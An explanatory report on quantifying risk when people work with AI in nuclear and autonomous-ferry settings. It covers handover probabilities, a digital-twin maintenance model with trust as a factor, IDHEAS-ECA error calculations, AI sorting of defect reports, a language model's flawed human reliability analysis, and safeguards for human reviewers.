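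The steps of H-SIA should transfer to reactors fairly easily, especially since its model of human behaviour came from nuclear crews. The ferry probabilities do not transfer, because a reactor has a crew with written procedures, and a separate protection system can shut it down if a handover fails.

Mascherona and colleagues give probabilities a limited role. They would first look for the causes of bad handovers, apply good engineering practice and add safety margins, then use a PRA if the plant has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable. Their analysis is qualitative, and they propose an automated reactor start-up as a first case study. A plant could follow the same order with a joint model, using it to add missing warnings and clarify responsibilities before anyone has reliable probabilities.

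### The costs of a joint model

Joint models grow quickly as factors are added. If each of Wen's 15 human factors is either present or absent, there are 2^15, or 32,768, combinations. Wen divides the factors into four groups: environment, system, personnel and task. Combining the factors within each group first, as in the table for noise and heat, takes only 76 entries, plus 16 to combine the groups. But this leaves out interactions between specific factors in different groups, such as a confusing display that is harmless until the operator is short of time.

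The ferry experiment had five factors with two levels each, or 32 combinations. Estimating the failure probability for every combination to within 0.1, at 95 percent confidence, would take up to about 100 runs each, or 3,200 in total. Cheng and colleagues kept only the three factors with a statistically significant effect on takeover time, which leaves eight combinations and about 800 runs. But in a small experiment, a factor can have a real effect without reaching statistical significance.

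Data on the AI are also scarce. In their introduction to the workshop proceedings, Ramos and colleagues write that past software failures do not indicate future behaviour, so analysts can't calculate an expected failure frequency. INL takes a less pessimistic view in its methods for protection software.

The result can also depend on the analyst. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that different people can produce different task analyses with H-SIA. Cheng and colleagues report that one earlier analysis of autonomous ships identified 22 human errors and another identified 190. The two analyses differed in scope, but a risk model with 190 human errors would take far more work to quantify and review than one with 22.

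Finally, analysts have to revisit a joint model whenever the AI or the human side changes. In the ferry experiment, participants with three ferries used the same automation as those with one. With 20 seconds available, the average probability of a late takeover was 0.125 for one ferry and 0.625 for three, if cases with and without a warning are equally common. A company that assigned more ferries to each operator would need a new analysis even if it did not change the software.

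A change to the software can also alter the operator's job. If an update let the ferry avoid two boats by itself, the operator would take over only for three or more. These cases would be rarer and probably harder, and the measured probabilities for two boats would no longer apply. Correa-Jullian and colleagues similarly argue that updates to driverless cars can change who does which task and which procedures the operators need.

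A concurrent task analysis can limit this work because it records where the agents depend on each other. If an update changes only how the ferry docks, and the operator's information and tasks in a collision stay the same, the analysts may be able to keep the takeover probabilities, but they have to test the takeover again if the update changes when the ferry sends a warning.

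## A maintenance model with trust in AI as a factor

The ferry operators had at most a minute to take over, but maintenance staff might work with the same AI tool for decades. A poor repair can affect the tool's predictions years later. The SoTeRiA Laboratory at the University of Illinois, which proposed the fire-watch method, is building a joint model of this longer collaboration. The model links a simulated pipe that slowly cracks, an AI digital twin that recommends maintenance, and the staff who act on its recommendations.

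The laboratory started with a project for the NRC. Fisher, Fargusson and colleagues (2023), in *On Modeling Human-Digital Twin Interactions and their Safety Risk Impact*, called their work the first to model how people interact with digital twins and how this affects plant risk. The US National Science Foundation funds the current project through a grant to the laboratory's director, Zahra Mohaghegh, according to NPRE News' *Mohaghegh awarded NSF mid-career grant* (2025). Bui's *Projects* lists the project as running from 2024 to 2027. In July 2026, Bui and colleagues described the model's structure but had no quantitative risk results.

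### One cycle through the model

The case study uses a simplified plant with two systems. A production system generates electricity, and a protection system has to prevent core damage if production fails. The AI monitors pipes connected to the production pumps. These pipes are exposed to stress corrosion cracking, in which cracks grow slowly in metal that is under tension in a corrosive environment.

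An NRC program called Extremely Low Probability of Rupture (xLPR) simulates the pipe. It calculates how cracks form and grow, and supplies the digital twin with the data that sensors would collect from a real pipe.

In the digital twin, a random forest, which is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, predicts how quickly the pipe will pass from one condition to a worse one. A Markov model uses these rates to calculate the probability of each condition at each time step. Suppose a sound pipe cracks with probability 0.01 per year and a cracked pipe starts to leak with probability 0.1 per year. A pipe that is sound today will leak within two years with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. If it is already cracked, the probability is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the twin's estimate of the pipe's present condition is accurate.

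The twin uses its forecast to recommend a maintenance strategy. The staff also receive the pipe data directly, so they can compare the recommendation with the data. Event trees describe the staff's tasks, and the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method supplies the error probabilities and completion times. A repair changes the condition of the simulated pipe, xLPR sends new data to the twin, and the cycle starts again.

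To link the pipe damage to plant risk, the laboratory uses a simulator of a generic pressurised water reactor, which calculates how the damaged pipe affects its pump. If the production system fails as a result, the PRA treats this as an initiating event and includes the probability that the protection system fails too. A parallel calculation estimates lost electricity production, and a financial analysis compares the costs of different maintenance strategies. An unnecessary repair, for example, might reduce production and give the staff another opportunity to make a mistake.

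Using an earlier version of the model, Beal (2025) found in *Temporal coupling of maintenance human performance, physical degradation, and digital twin models* that maintenance based on a digital twin reduced the mean probability of a leak over the pipe's lifetime by 80 percent. This result is for the pipe alone, and the effect on plant risk could be much smaller. If leaks from such pipes accounted for 5 percent of the core damage frequency, an 80 percent reduction would lower the total by only 4 percent.

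The result also comes entirely from simulation, which could favour the twin. In the newer version, the random forest learns from fracture-mechanics equations, and xLPR uses the same kind of physics to simulate the pipe. If both leave out a cause of cracking found in real plants, the twin will predict cracking well in the simulation but poorly in service.

### How IDHEAS-ECA calculates an error probability

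The formula for each mental function, such as understanding or deciding, appears in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*:

P(function fails) = base probability × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ recovery factor

The base probability depends on three performance-influencing factors: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17 factors supply the weights, w. A weight is the error rate under a given condition divided by the error rate without it, so a weight of 2 means the condition doubles the error rate. The recovery factor is normally 1, but an analyst can raise it if the staff have a realistic chance to notice and correct the error.

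Suppose an engineer has to work out why a pipe's readings have changed. The conditions are invented, but the values come from the NRC's tables:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Base: the engineer has trained for the situation but rarely meets it | 0.01 |
| Base: some information is temporarily missing | 0.005 |
| Combined base, 1 − (0.99 × 0.995) | 0.015 |
| Weight: the system's behaviour is hard to predict | 2 |
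| Weight: time pressure | 2 |
| Total multiplier, 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| Probability of misunderstanding the situation | 0.045 |

If a later inspection gave the engineer a good chance to correct the mistake, the analyst might use a recovery factor of 2, which would lower the result to about 0.022. The analyst then repeats the calculation for the other functions and combines the results with the probability that time runs out.

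The two weights of 2 produce a multiplier of 3, not 4, because the formula adds each weight's increase above 1 instead of multiplying the weights. The difference is greater for large weights, as two weights of 10 give 19 but would give 100 if multiplied. An NRC project has examined the technical basis for this addition through a literature review and interviews with developers of HRA methods.

The conditions in the tables can only make errors more likely. An analyst therefore credits a useful AI tool by removing a difficulty from the calculation. If the digital twin supplied the missing information in the example, the base probability would drop from 0.015 to 0.01 and the final probability from 0.045 to 0.03. Even with every difficulty removed, the method assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to a failure of understanding or decision-making, before any credit for recovery.

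### Transparency and trust as new factors

Bui and colleagues add AI transparency and the operator's trust in AI to the list of performance-influencing factors. This would let analysts estimate how a design choice, such as showing the reasons for a recommendation, affects human error and, in turn, plant risk.

They describe both factors as missing from existing HRA methods, but this is only partly true of transparency. IDHEAS-ECA already has a factor for the transparency of the plant's systems and instruments, and that factor supplied one of the weights of 2 in the example. It also has a weight of 9 for carrying out an action when the division of work between people and automation is unclear.

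The method has no factor for trust in a machine, though some of its conditions are similar. One is a procedure that does not tell staff to look for confirming data when the available data may mislead them. This condition has a weight of 30 for understanding and decision-making. If staff accept a wrong recommendation without checking it, an analyst could attribute this to the procedure, to excessive trust or to both. Including both could count the same cause twice.

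The laboratory plans to estimate the new weights in experiments that connect its reactor simulator to an AI-driven digital twin. The researchers will measure how often people make errors under different levels of trust and transparency. Bui and colleagues describe the experiments as under way in one part of their paper and as planned in another, and give no results.

Experimenters can vary transparency fairly easily by showing or hiding the reasons for a recommendation. Trust is harder to vary, but they could raise it in some participants by first giving them a long series of correct recommendations. If they only asked participants how much they trusted the AI, those with high trust might also differ in other ways, such as experience, and the weight for trust would include the effect of those differences.

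The model covers maintenance staff, who may have days to decide what to do about a slowly growing crack. If the participants instead have to respond to a reactor disturbance within minutes, the laboratory will need evidence that the same weights apply to maintenance.

In *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) show how much uncertainty a shortage of data could cause. They tested a simplified version of the IDHEAS-ECA formula on artificial data resembling the NRC's database. In their three example cases, the 95th percentile of the error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. They warn that this ratio can reach 5 to 10 when a condition has fewer than three data entries.

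They also assumed that every weight lies between 1 and 5. For a condition with no data, the estimate stayed spread over that range. An analyst who made the same assumption for trust would exclude a weight of 10 from the start, although the NRC's tables include weights up to 50.

### When high trust is safer

Even a precisely measured weight for trust could be misleading, because trust has opposite effects when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that maintenance staff fail to prevent a pipe failure with these probabilities:

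| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Low trust | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Staff with high trust nearly always act on a correct recommendation, but accept half of the wrong ones. Staff with low trust catch most of the AI's errors, but also reject or delay some correct recommendations. If the AI is wrong with probability q, the totals are:

High trust: (1 − q) × 0.001 + q × 0.5

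Low trust: (1 − q) × 0.01 + q × 0.05

The totals are equal when q is 0.009 ÷ 0.459, or about 0.02, so high trust is safer only if the AI is wrong in less than about 2 percent of cases.

| AI wrong in | Total with high trust | Total with low trust | High trust ÷ low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of cases | 0.0015 | 0.0100 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.0060 | 0.0104 | 0.58 |
| 2% | 0.0110 | 0.0108 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 0.0260 | 0.0120 | 2.2 |
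| 50% | 0.2505 | 0.0300 | 8.4 |

The difference also affects plant risk. Suppose the staff face such a decision once in ten years, and the protection system fails with probability 0.001 after a pipe failure. With high trust, the core damage frequency from these events is 0.1 × 0.006 × 0.001, or 0.0000006 per year, if the AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases, and 0.0000026 if it is wrong in 5 percent. With low trust, the frequency rises only from about 0.0000010 to 0.0000012.

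A single multiplier for trust would have to represent every value in the last column of the table, which ranges from 0.15 to 8.4 even though the staff behave the same way in every row. An experiment could easily produce the wrong value. Researchers might make the AI wrong half the time to collect enough data on wrong recommendations, and would then find that high trust multiplies failures by 8.4. With a real tool that was wrong in 1 percent of cases, high trust would instead reduce failures by 42 percent.

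An analyst can avoid this by giving trust a separate weight for each case. When the AI is right, the base is 0.001 and low trust has a weight of 10. When the AI is wrong, the base is 0.05 and high trust has a weight of 10. Since IDHEAS-ECA does not use weights below 1, the harmless level of trust must be "high" in the first case and "low" in the second. The analyst then uses the AI's error rate to combine the two cases, and can update that rate without repeating the experiment, provided the staff's behaviour stays the same.

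The case where the AI is wrong may also need its own base probability. The NRC gives 0.3 for a failure of understanding when key information is misleading, which seems to fit a wrong AI recommendation. But multiplying 0.3 by a weight of 10 gives 3, which is not a valid probability. The 0.3 presumably already includes some reliance on the misleading information, so adding a weight for high trust could count part of the effect twice.

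As with the control room adviser, staff who can tell right recommendations from wrong ones get the best result. If they had the lower failure probability in each column of the first table, their total failure probability at an AI error rate of 1 percent would be about 0.0015, a quarter of the high-trust figure.

Transparency might help staff get closer to this. Suppose the twin shows the readings behind each recommendation, which halves the share of wrong recommendations the high-trust group accepts, from 0.5 to 0.25. High trust would then be safer up to an AI error rate of about 4.3 percent, instead of 2 percent. A convincing but false explanation could have the opposite effect. The weight for transparency therefore also has to depend on whether the AI is right, and probably on the level of trust, because staff who already check every recommendation have less to gain. Adding separate weights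 for trust and transparency would leave out that interaction.

### How poor repairs affect later predictions

A digital twin's error rate can also depend on what the staff did earlier. If a repair leaves part of a crack in the pipe but the staff record it as complete, the twin models the pipe as sound. With the rates used earlier, it then predicts a leak within two years with probability 0.001, when the correct figure is 0.19. The twin might therefore recommend a later inspection than the pipe needs, which would give the crack more time to grow.

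A simple fault tree would contain "poor repair" and "twin misses the crack" as separate basic events with fixed probabilities. For illustration, assume that one repair in ten is poor and that the twin's performance depends on the quality of the repair:

| | Good repair | Poor repair |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repairs | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Serious crack before the next inspection | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Twin misses the crack | 0.02 | 0.4 |

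The probability of a serious crack that the twin misses is:

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.0082

An analyst who had tested the twin only on well-repaired pipes would use a miss probability of 0.02 throughout. Multiplying this by the average probability of a serious crack, 0.029, would give about 0.0006, which is 14 times too low. Averaging the miss probability over all repairs would raise it to 0.058, but the product would still be too low, at 0.0017, because the pipes most likely to crack are also the ones for which the twin is most often wrong.

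The feedback can also reduce risk. If the sensors detect the remaining crack soon after the repair, the twin can recommend another repair before the crack becomes serious. A fault tree that counted every poor repair as a lasting fault would then overstate the risk.

If these conditional probabilities were known, an analyst could put them into an ordinary event tree. The coupled model is meant to calculate them and track how they change over several repairs. Beal describes the two-way link between the simulated pipe and the people who maintain it as one of the thesis's new contributions.

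Trust might change over the same period. After one missed crack, a maintenance team could move from high to low trust. If the twin is wrong in 1 percent of cases, the team's failure probability would then rise from 0.006 to about 0.010, even though the twin is no less accurate than before. Bui and colleagues' model includes trust but has no rule for how trust changes after a good or bad prediction.

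Another of the laboratory's projects, which did not involve AI, provides some numerical evidence for the importance of repairs. Bui and colleagues simulated two emergency diesel generators over 40 years in 12-hour steps to estimate the alpha factor for failures that disable both. Vibration could crack a coupling in each generator's oil system, and a poor repair could leave the coupling misaligned, which made cracking more likely.

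For this coupling, the simulation gave an alpha factor of about 0.0023, compared with 0.0138 in the industry data for the generators as a whole. Only one of the 52 recorded generator failures involved the coupling, so replacing its share of the industry value with the simulated result reduced the overall factor by 1.6 percent, to 0.0136. The probability of a poor repair contributed more to the uncertainty in the simulated value than any other input.

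Bui and colleagues conclude that maintenance is the main reason why the two generators fail together in this model. The analysis shows only that better data on repairs would improve the estimate more than better data on the metal. An input can dominate the uncertainty because its value is poorly known, even if another input has more influence on the average result.

In the generator study, shared maintenance practices can also cause redundant components to deteriorate at the same time. A digital twin that recommends maintenance for several pipes could have the same effect, because a single error in its predicted rate of crack growth might delay repairs on all of them. The basic events for those pipes would then no longer be independent, even if different staff repaired each one.

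There is little data to check the coupled model as a whole. Beal extended probabilistic validation, the laboratory's method of judging a simulation by the uncertainty in its results, to cases with no data on maintenance performance. As with the fire watch, the method can't show what the model leaves out. A plant already using a digital twin could test one important link directly by comparing the twin's error rates on recently repaired pipes and on pipes that had never needed repair.

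## AI that sorts defect reports and drafts safety documents

The digital twin in the Illinois model has so far run only in simulation, but most US plants already use AI for maintenance and licensing paperwork. In October 2026, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been able to adopt AI tools that year and that most had. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the article at length. The article covers language models from two suppliers, Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon. The models' output goes to people, and the models have no part in plant operations.

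Atomic Canyon's Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant became available to the whole North American fleet in August. According to Atomic Canyon (2026), the assistant answers questions in plain language, cites the source records, and searches reports of past events by meaning as well as by keyword. A troubleshooting function is in development.

AI also drafts documents. INL has studied using AI to interpret a plant's technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence) and to draft requests to change them (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, 2025). TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, uses AI to check designs and prepare permit documents, according to its founder, Bill Gates (Cowboy State Daily, *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026).

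Equipment AI, a newer product from Nuclearn, is closer to operations. Nuclearn (2026) announced in July that it was in use at several plants, where it combines sensor data with work orders and defect reports to diagnose equipment alarms in real time. Engineers decide how to respond to the diagnosis. If a control room crew used the tool during a disturbance, it would have an advisory role within Bye's control loop, even without access to the controls.

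### Sorting defect reports

Plant staff record problems in condition reports, which cover anything from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe. Experienced employees spend tens of hours reviewing them, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. Nuclearn's CAP AI sorts the reports automatically and sends them to the right people.

The best-known figure for this automation, 87 percent of more than 38,000 reports, comes from an investor in Nuclearn. SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* attributes it to CAP AI and a second tool, which carries out evaluations under the Maintenance Rule, an NRC regulation that requires plants to monitor how well important equipment performs. Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* reports that SJF Ventures took part in Nuclearn's $10.5 million funding round.

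The figure measures how much work the tools took over, not how often they were right. It amounts to about 33,000 reports. If auditors re-read a random sample of 300 and found no errors, they could conclude only that fewer than about 1 percent of all the reports were wrong, which still allows up to about 330 errors.

Overall accuracy would also be a poor measure of how well a classifier handles the reports that matter for safety. If 1 percent of the reports described serious defects, a classifier that labelled every report as minor would be 99 percent accurate. A random sample of 300 reports would contain about three that described serious defects, too few to estimate how often the classifier mislabels them.

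### From a misread report to an unavailable pump

Suppose a worker reports a slow oil leak on a standby pump. The leak looks trivial, but it would make the pump fail soon after starting. The classifier gives the report a low priority, so nobody repairs the pump for three months. The pump will be unavailable if the plant needs it during that time.

For illustration, assume that a defect of this kind occurs once in ten years. Staff repair the pump within 0.01 years, or about four days, if the report is sorted correctly, and after 0.25 years if it is not. With perfect sorting, the defect makes the pump unavailable for this fraction of the time:

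0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

If the classifier misreads 2 percent of these reports, the fraction becomes:

0.1 × (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.25) = 0.00148

The misread reports therefore raise the unavailability from this defect by 48 percent. People misread reports too, so the effect of introducing AI depends on the difference between its error rate and theirs. If staff used to misread 1 percent of reports, the unavailability was 0.00124 before the classifier was introduced, and the classifier raised it by about 19 percent.

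An analyst can put the misread report into the PRA in two ways. The first is as a separate basic event, similar to a pre-initiator error, with a contribution of 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.24, or 0.00048, where 0.24 is the extra delay in years. Human reliability analysis normally covers errors such as leaving a valve closed or setting an instrument wrongly, but here the fault was already in the pump, and the human part is that nobody checked the classifier's decision.

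The second way is to include the delay in the pump's general unavailability, which comes from plant records. This is simpler, and the total can be correct. An analyst who used both methods would count the delay twice.

### Why the cause can disappear into equipment data

When the pump fails, the maintenance record will probably list loss of oil as the cause. The misread report is in another database, and staff would have to search for it to connect it to the failure. The failure then raises the recorded failure rate of pumps, and nothing in the PRA identifies AI as a cause.

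The data are also slow to show a change. If an analyst averages ten years of records and the plant used the classifier only in the last year, the average unavailability rises by 5 percent, from 0.001 to about 0.00105, when the real increase is 48 percent. The average would take another nine years to show the full increase, and the plant might change the software several times before then.

AI can affect a plant's records as well as its equipment. INL has also developed AI that reads operators' logs to track equipment reliability and availability. *Informing Plant Asset Reliability and Availability Through AI-Driven Analysis of Operator Logs* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2026) describes this tracking as necessary but costly and labour-intensive. If such a tool misread the same wording as the classifier, the plant could both delay the repair and omit the resulting downtime from its data.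 The PRA would then understate the pump's unavailability while it was rising.

An auditor can look for these cases by taking each serious equipment failure, collecting the earlier condition reports on that component, and checking how the classifier sorted them. This takes far less reading than a large random sample and concentrates on errors that had consequences, but it misses defects that staff happened to repair in time.

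### One classifier at many plants

In the example, the classifier misreads a serious report about one pump once in 500 years. A reactor with 100 similar components would have one such case every five years, too few for its staff to notice a pattern. Nuclearn's technology is in use at more than 60 reactors in North America, according to VCAonline. If they all used this classifier with the same error rate, they would have about 12 cases a year in total.

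The errors would also be similar across plants. A fixed model that misreads "slight weeping at the seal" at one plant will probably misread it at the next, whereas human reviewers at different plants would be more likely to disagree. The errors would be less similar if each plant trained the classifier on its own reports.

The same weakness can undermine redundancy within a plant. Suppose a bad batch of seals makes two redundant pumps leak, and workers describe both leaks in nearly the same words. If the classifier had an independent 2 percent chance of misreading each report, it would have a 0.04 percent chance of misreading both. With identical wording, that chance rises to 2 percent, fifty times as high. A correct reading of either report might have led staff to inspect both pumps.

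A PRA for a single plant would include the second problem if the analyst knew to look for it, but it would not show that dozens of other plants had the same hidden fault. The supplier or an industry body is better placed to find the pattern, provided plants report misread cases to each other. Twelve cases a year would be enough to investigate.

### A language model's attempt at human reliability analysis

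AI can also affect a PRA more directly, by helping to write it. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) tested Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1 on IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC method that the Illinois team uses for maintenance staff. The test scenario was a steam generator tube rupture, in which radioactive water leaks from the reactor's cooling circuit into the steam system.

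The model first wrote a simple and a complicated version of the accident without any plant data or procedures. It then analysed both with IDHEAS-ECA, and two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

The scenarios were technically coherent, with realistic alarms, procedures and time limits. Some details may have come from different plant designs, such as the pressures at which emergency cooling starts and the main steam lines close. The experts found more serious problems in the analysis:

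- It left out required steps, including the account of how the accident unfolds, the timeline and the task analysis.
- It treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate human failures, although operators alternate between them and analysts usually model them as one. It also listed two further failures that belong within these actions.
- It gave credit for warning signs before the reactor shut down, while a PRA normally counts only the cues in the emergency procedures.
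- It described some performance-influencing factors as positive, which IDHEAS-ECA does not allow.
- It named "dominant" failure modes before anyone had calculated a probability.

These mistakes could make a risk estimate too high or too low. If an analyst assigned a probability of 0.01 to each of the four overlapping failures, and any one was enough to fail the task, the total would be about 0.04, four times the value for a single failure. Mistakenly treating a factor as positive would make the estimate too low.

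Hildebrandt and Arigi conclude that the model was unsuitable for formal analysis but could help with scenarios, brainstorming and documentation. They suggest linking a language model to a knowledge graph, a structured database of the method's steps and permitted terms. Software could then reject a "positive" factor automatically, but it would be less useful for catching a plausible but wrong assumption about the plant.

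The test covered one model and one type of accident, and newer models may follow the method better. The conditions also made errors easier to find, because the reviewers knew the method thoroughly and their task was to criticise the output. An analyst who has approved fifty good drafts under a deadline might read the next one less carefully.

### Safeguards for expert reviewers

Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, argues in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026) that this change in the reviewer is the main risk. He thinks the important question is "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" He presented the paper at the same July conference as Bye.

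A licensing review can take months and involves several people, so reviewers have more time than a control room crew to find a mistake. But over those months they can get used to accepting the AI's output and lose practice in doing the work themselves. Each may also assume that someone else has checked the output. In one experiment Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag.

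An analyst should be careful about counting layers of review as independent. If two reviewers rely on the same AI summary and miss the same errors, the second review does not protect against them.

Stein proposes five safeguards:

- For findings that matter for safety, a qualified reviewer makes an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output.
- The AI's output shows its uncertainty, assumptions and known limits prominently.
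- Every finding has a link to the requirement or document that supports it.
- Staff regularly do some reviews without AI, to keep their skills.
- A named person is responsible for each judgement, and the organisation monitors how reviewers behave.

The monitoring includes measuring how often reviewers accept or change the AI's output, and how many deliberately inserted errors they find in blind tests. Stein also wants independent audits to examine the whole process, including the people, not just the AI's output.

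Blind tests would give an analyst a measured probability that reviewers catch an error, but small tests can detect only large changes. Suppose reviewers normally find 90 percent of inserted errors and a yearly test contains 20. Even if their detection rate had not changed, they would find 16 or fewer about 13 percent of the time, so a result of 16 would be weak evidence of a decline, while a result of 12 would be strong evidence.

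The first safeguard protects the reviewer's independence most directly, but loses much of the time the AI saves. Stein therefore limits it to findings where an undetected error would justify the extra time. If the AI decides which findings qualify, a reviewer may never assess the important ones independently.

Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear reviews. He relies mainly on evidence from aviation and medicine, including experiments in which people followed wrong advice. In a medical study he cites, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from biased AI, so links and stated reasons may not be enough without an independent assessment.

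### Objections to AI in licensing

Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra object to using AI in nuclear licensing and see it as part of wider pressure on regulators. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) reports that AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Its subtitle describes the result as the undermining of nuclear regulation.

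Stein also warns that formal rules for independent review will not work if reviewers who challenge the AI's findings are penalised for causing delay. A company that adopts AI to get a licence sooner may have little reason to spend the saved time on a second assessment.

Automatic drafting could also leave design weaknesses undiscovered. An engineer who writes a safety analysis has to work out how the plant could fail, and may discover a weakness in the design along the way, whereas someone who edits a finished draft can correct its mistakes without going through the same reasoning.

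The industry replies that experts remain in charge. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at INL, told Cowboy State Daily that AI can get a user "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but that the expert must examine the result and is responsible for it. He says the time saved on drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, presents the tools as a way to help workers do more, not to replace them.

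This reply is reasonable for a draft that the expert could have written and has time to check. But it depends on the reviewer's ability to find errors, which Stein expects to decline. The expert also cannot tell from Harter's percentages which parts of a draft are wrong. A plant could test the claim by inserting errors into AI drafts and colleagues' drafts, then comparing how many errors experts find in each and how long each review takes.

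### When the tool chooses what the reviewer reads

Nuclear licensing involves more documents than one person can easily read. The application to extend the operation of Diablo Canyon, a plant in California, had 3,000 pages, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A reviewer who uses AI to search these documents may see only the passages the AI selects.

Suppose one old test report contradicts a claim in the safety analysis. The search tool finds the report with probability 0.95, and a reviewer who sees it recognises the problem with probability 0.9. If the tool and the reviewer were independent barriers, the probability of missing the problem would be 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. But a reviewer can't recognise a problem in a report that the tool has left out. The correct probability is:

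0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145

This is 29 times the product. Even a perfect reviewer would miss 5 percent of such problems.

The analyst can still take the two numbers from separate tests, one of the search tool and one of reviewers who receive the report, but must combine them in the right order. This works only if the reviewer's 0.9 stays the same when the tool presents the report. If the tool summarises the contradiction as a minor discrepancy, or lists the report last among fifty results, the reviewer may recognise the problem much less often.

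A reviewer can use citations to check what the AI has written, but not to find reports it left out. Finding omitted reports requires another method, such as searching the records manually or checking a list of every test on the equipment.

Blind tests have the same limitation if the testers insert errors only into the AI's drafts, because every error the reviewers are supposed to find is then visible in the draft. To measure the 0.145, the testers would have to place contradictory reports in a test copy of the records before the AI searches it, then count how many of the contradictions appear in the finished review.
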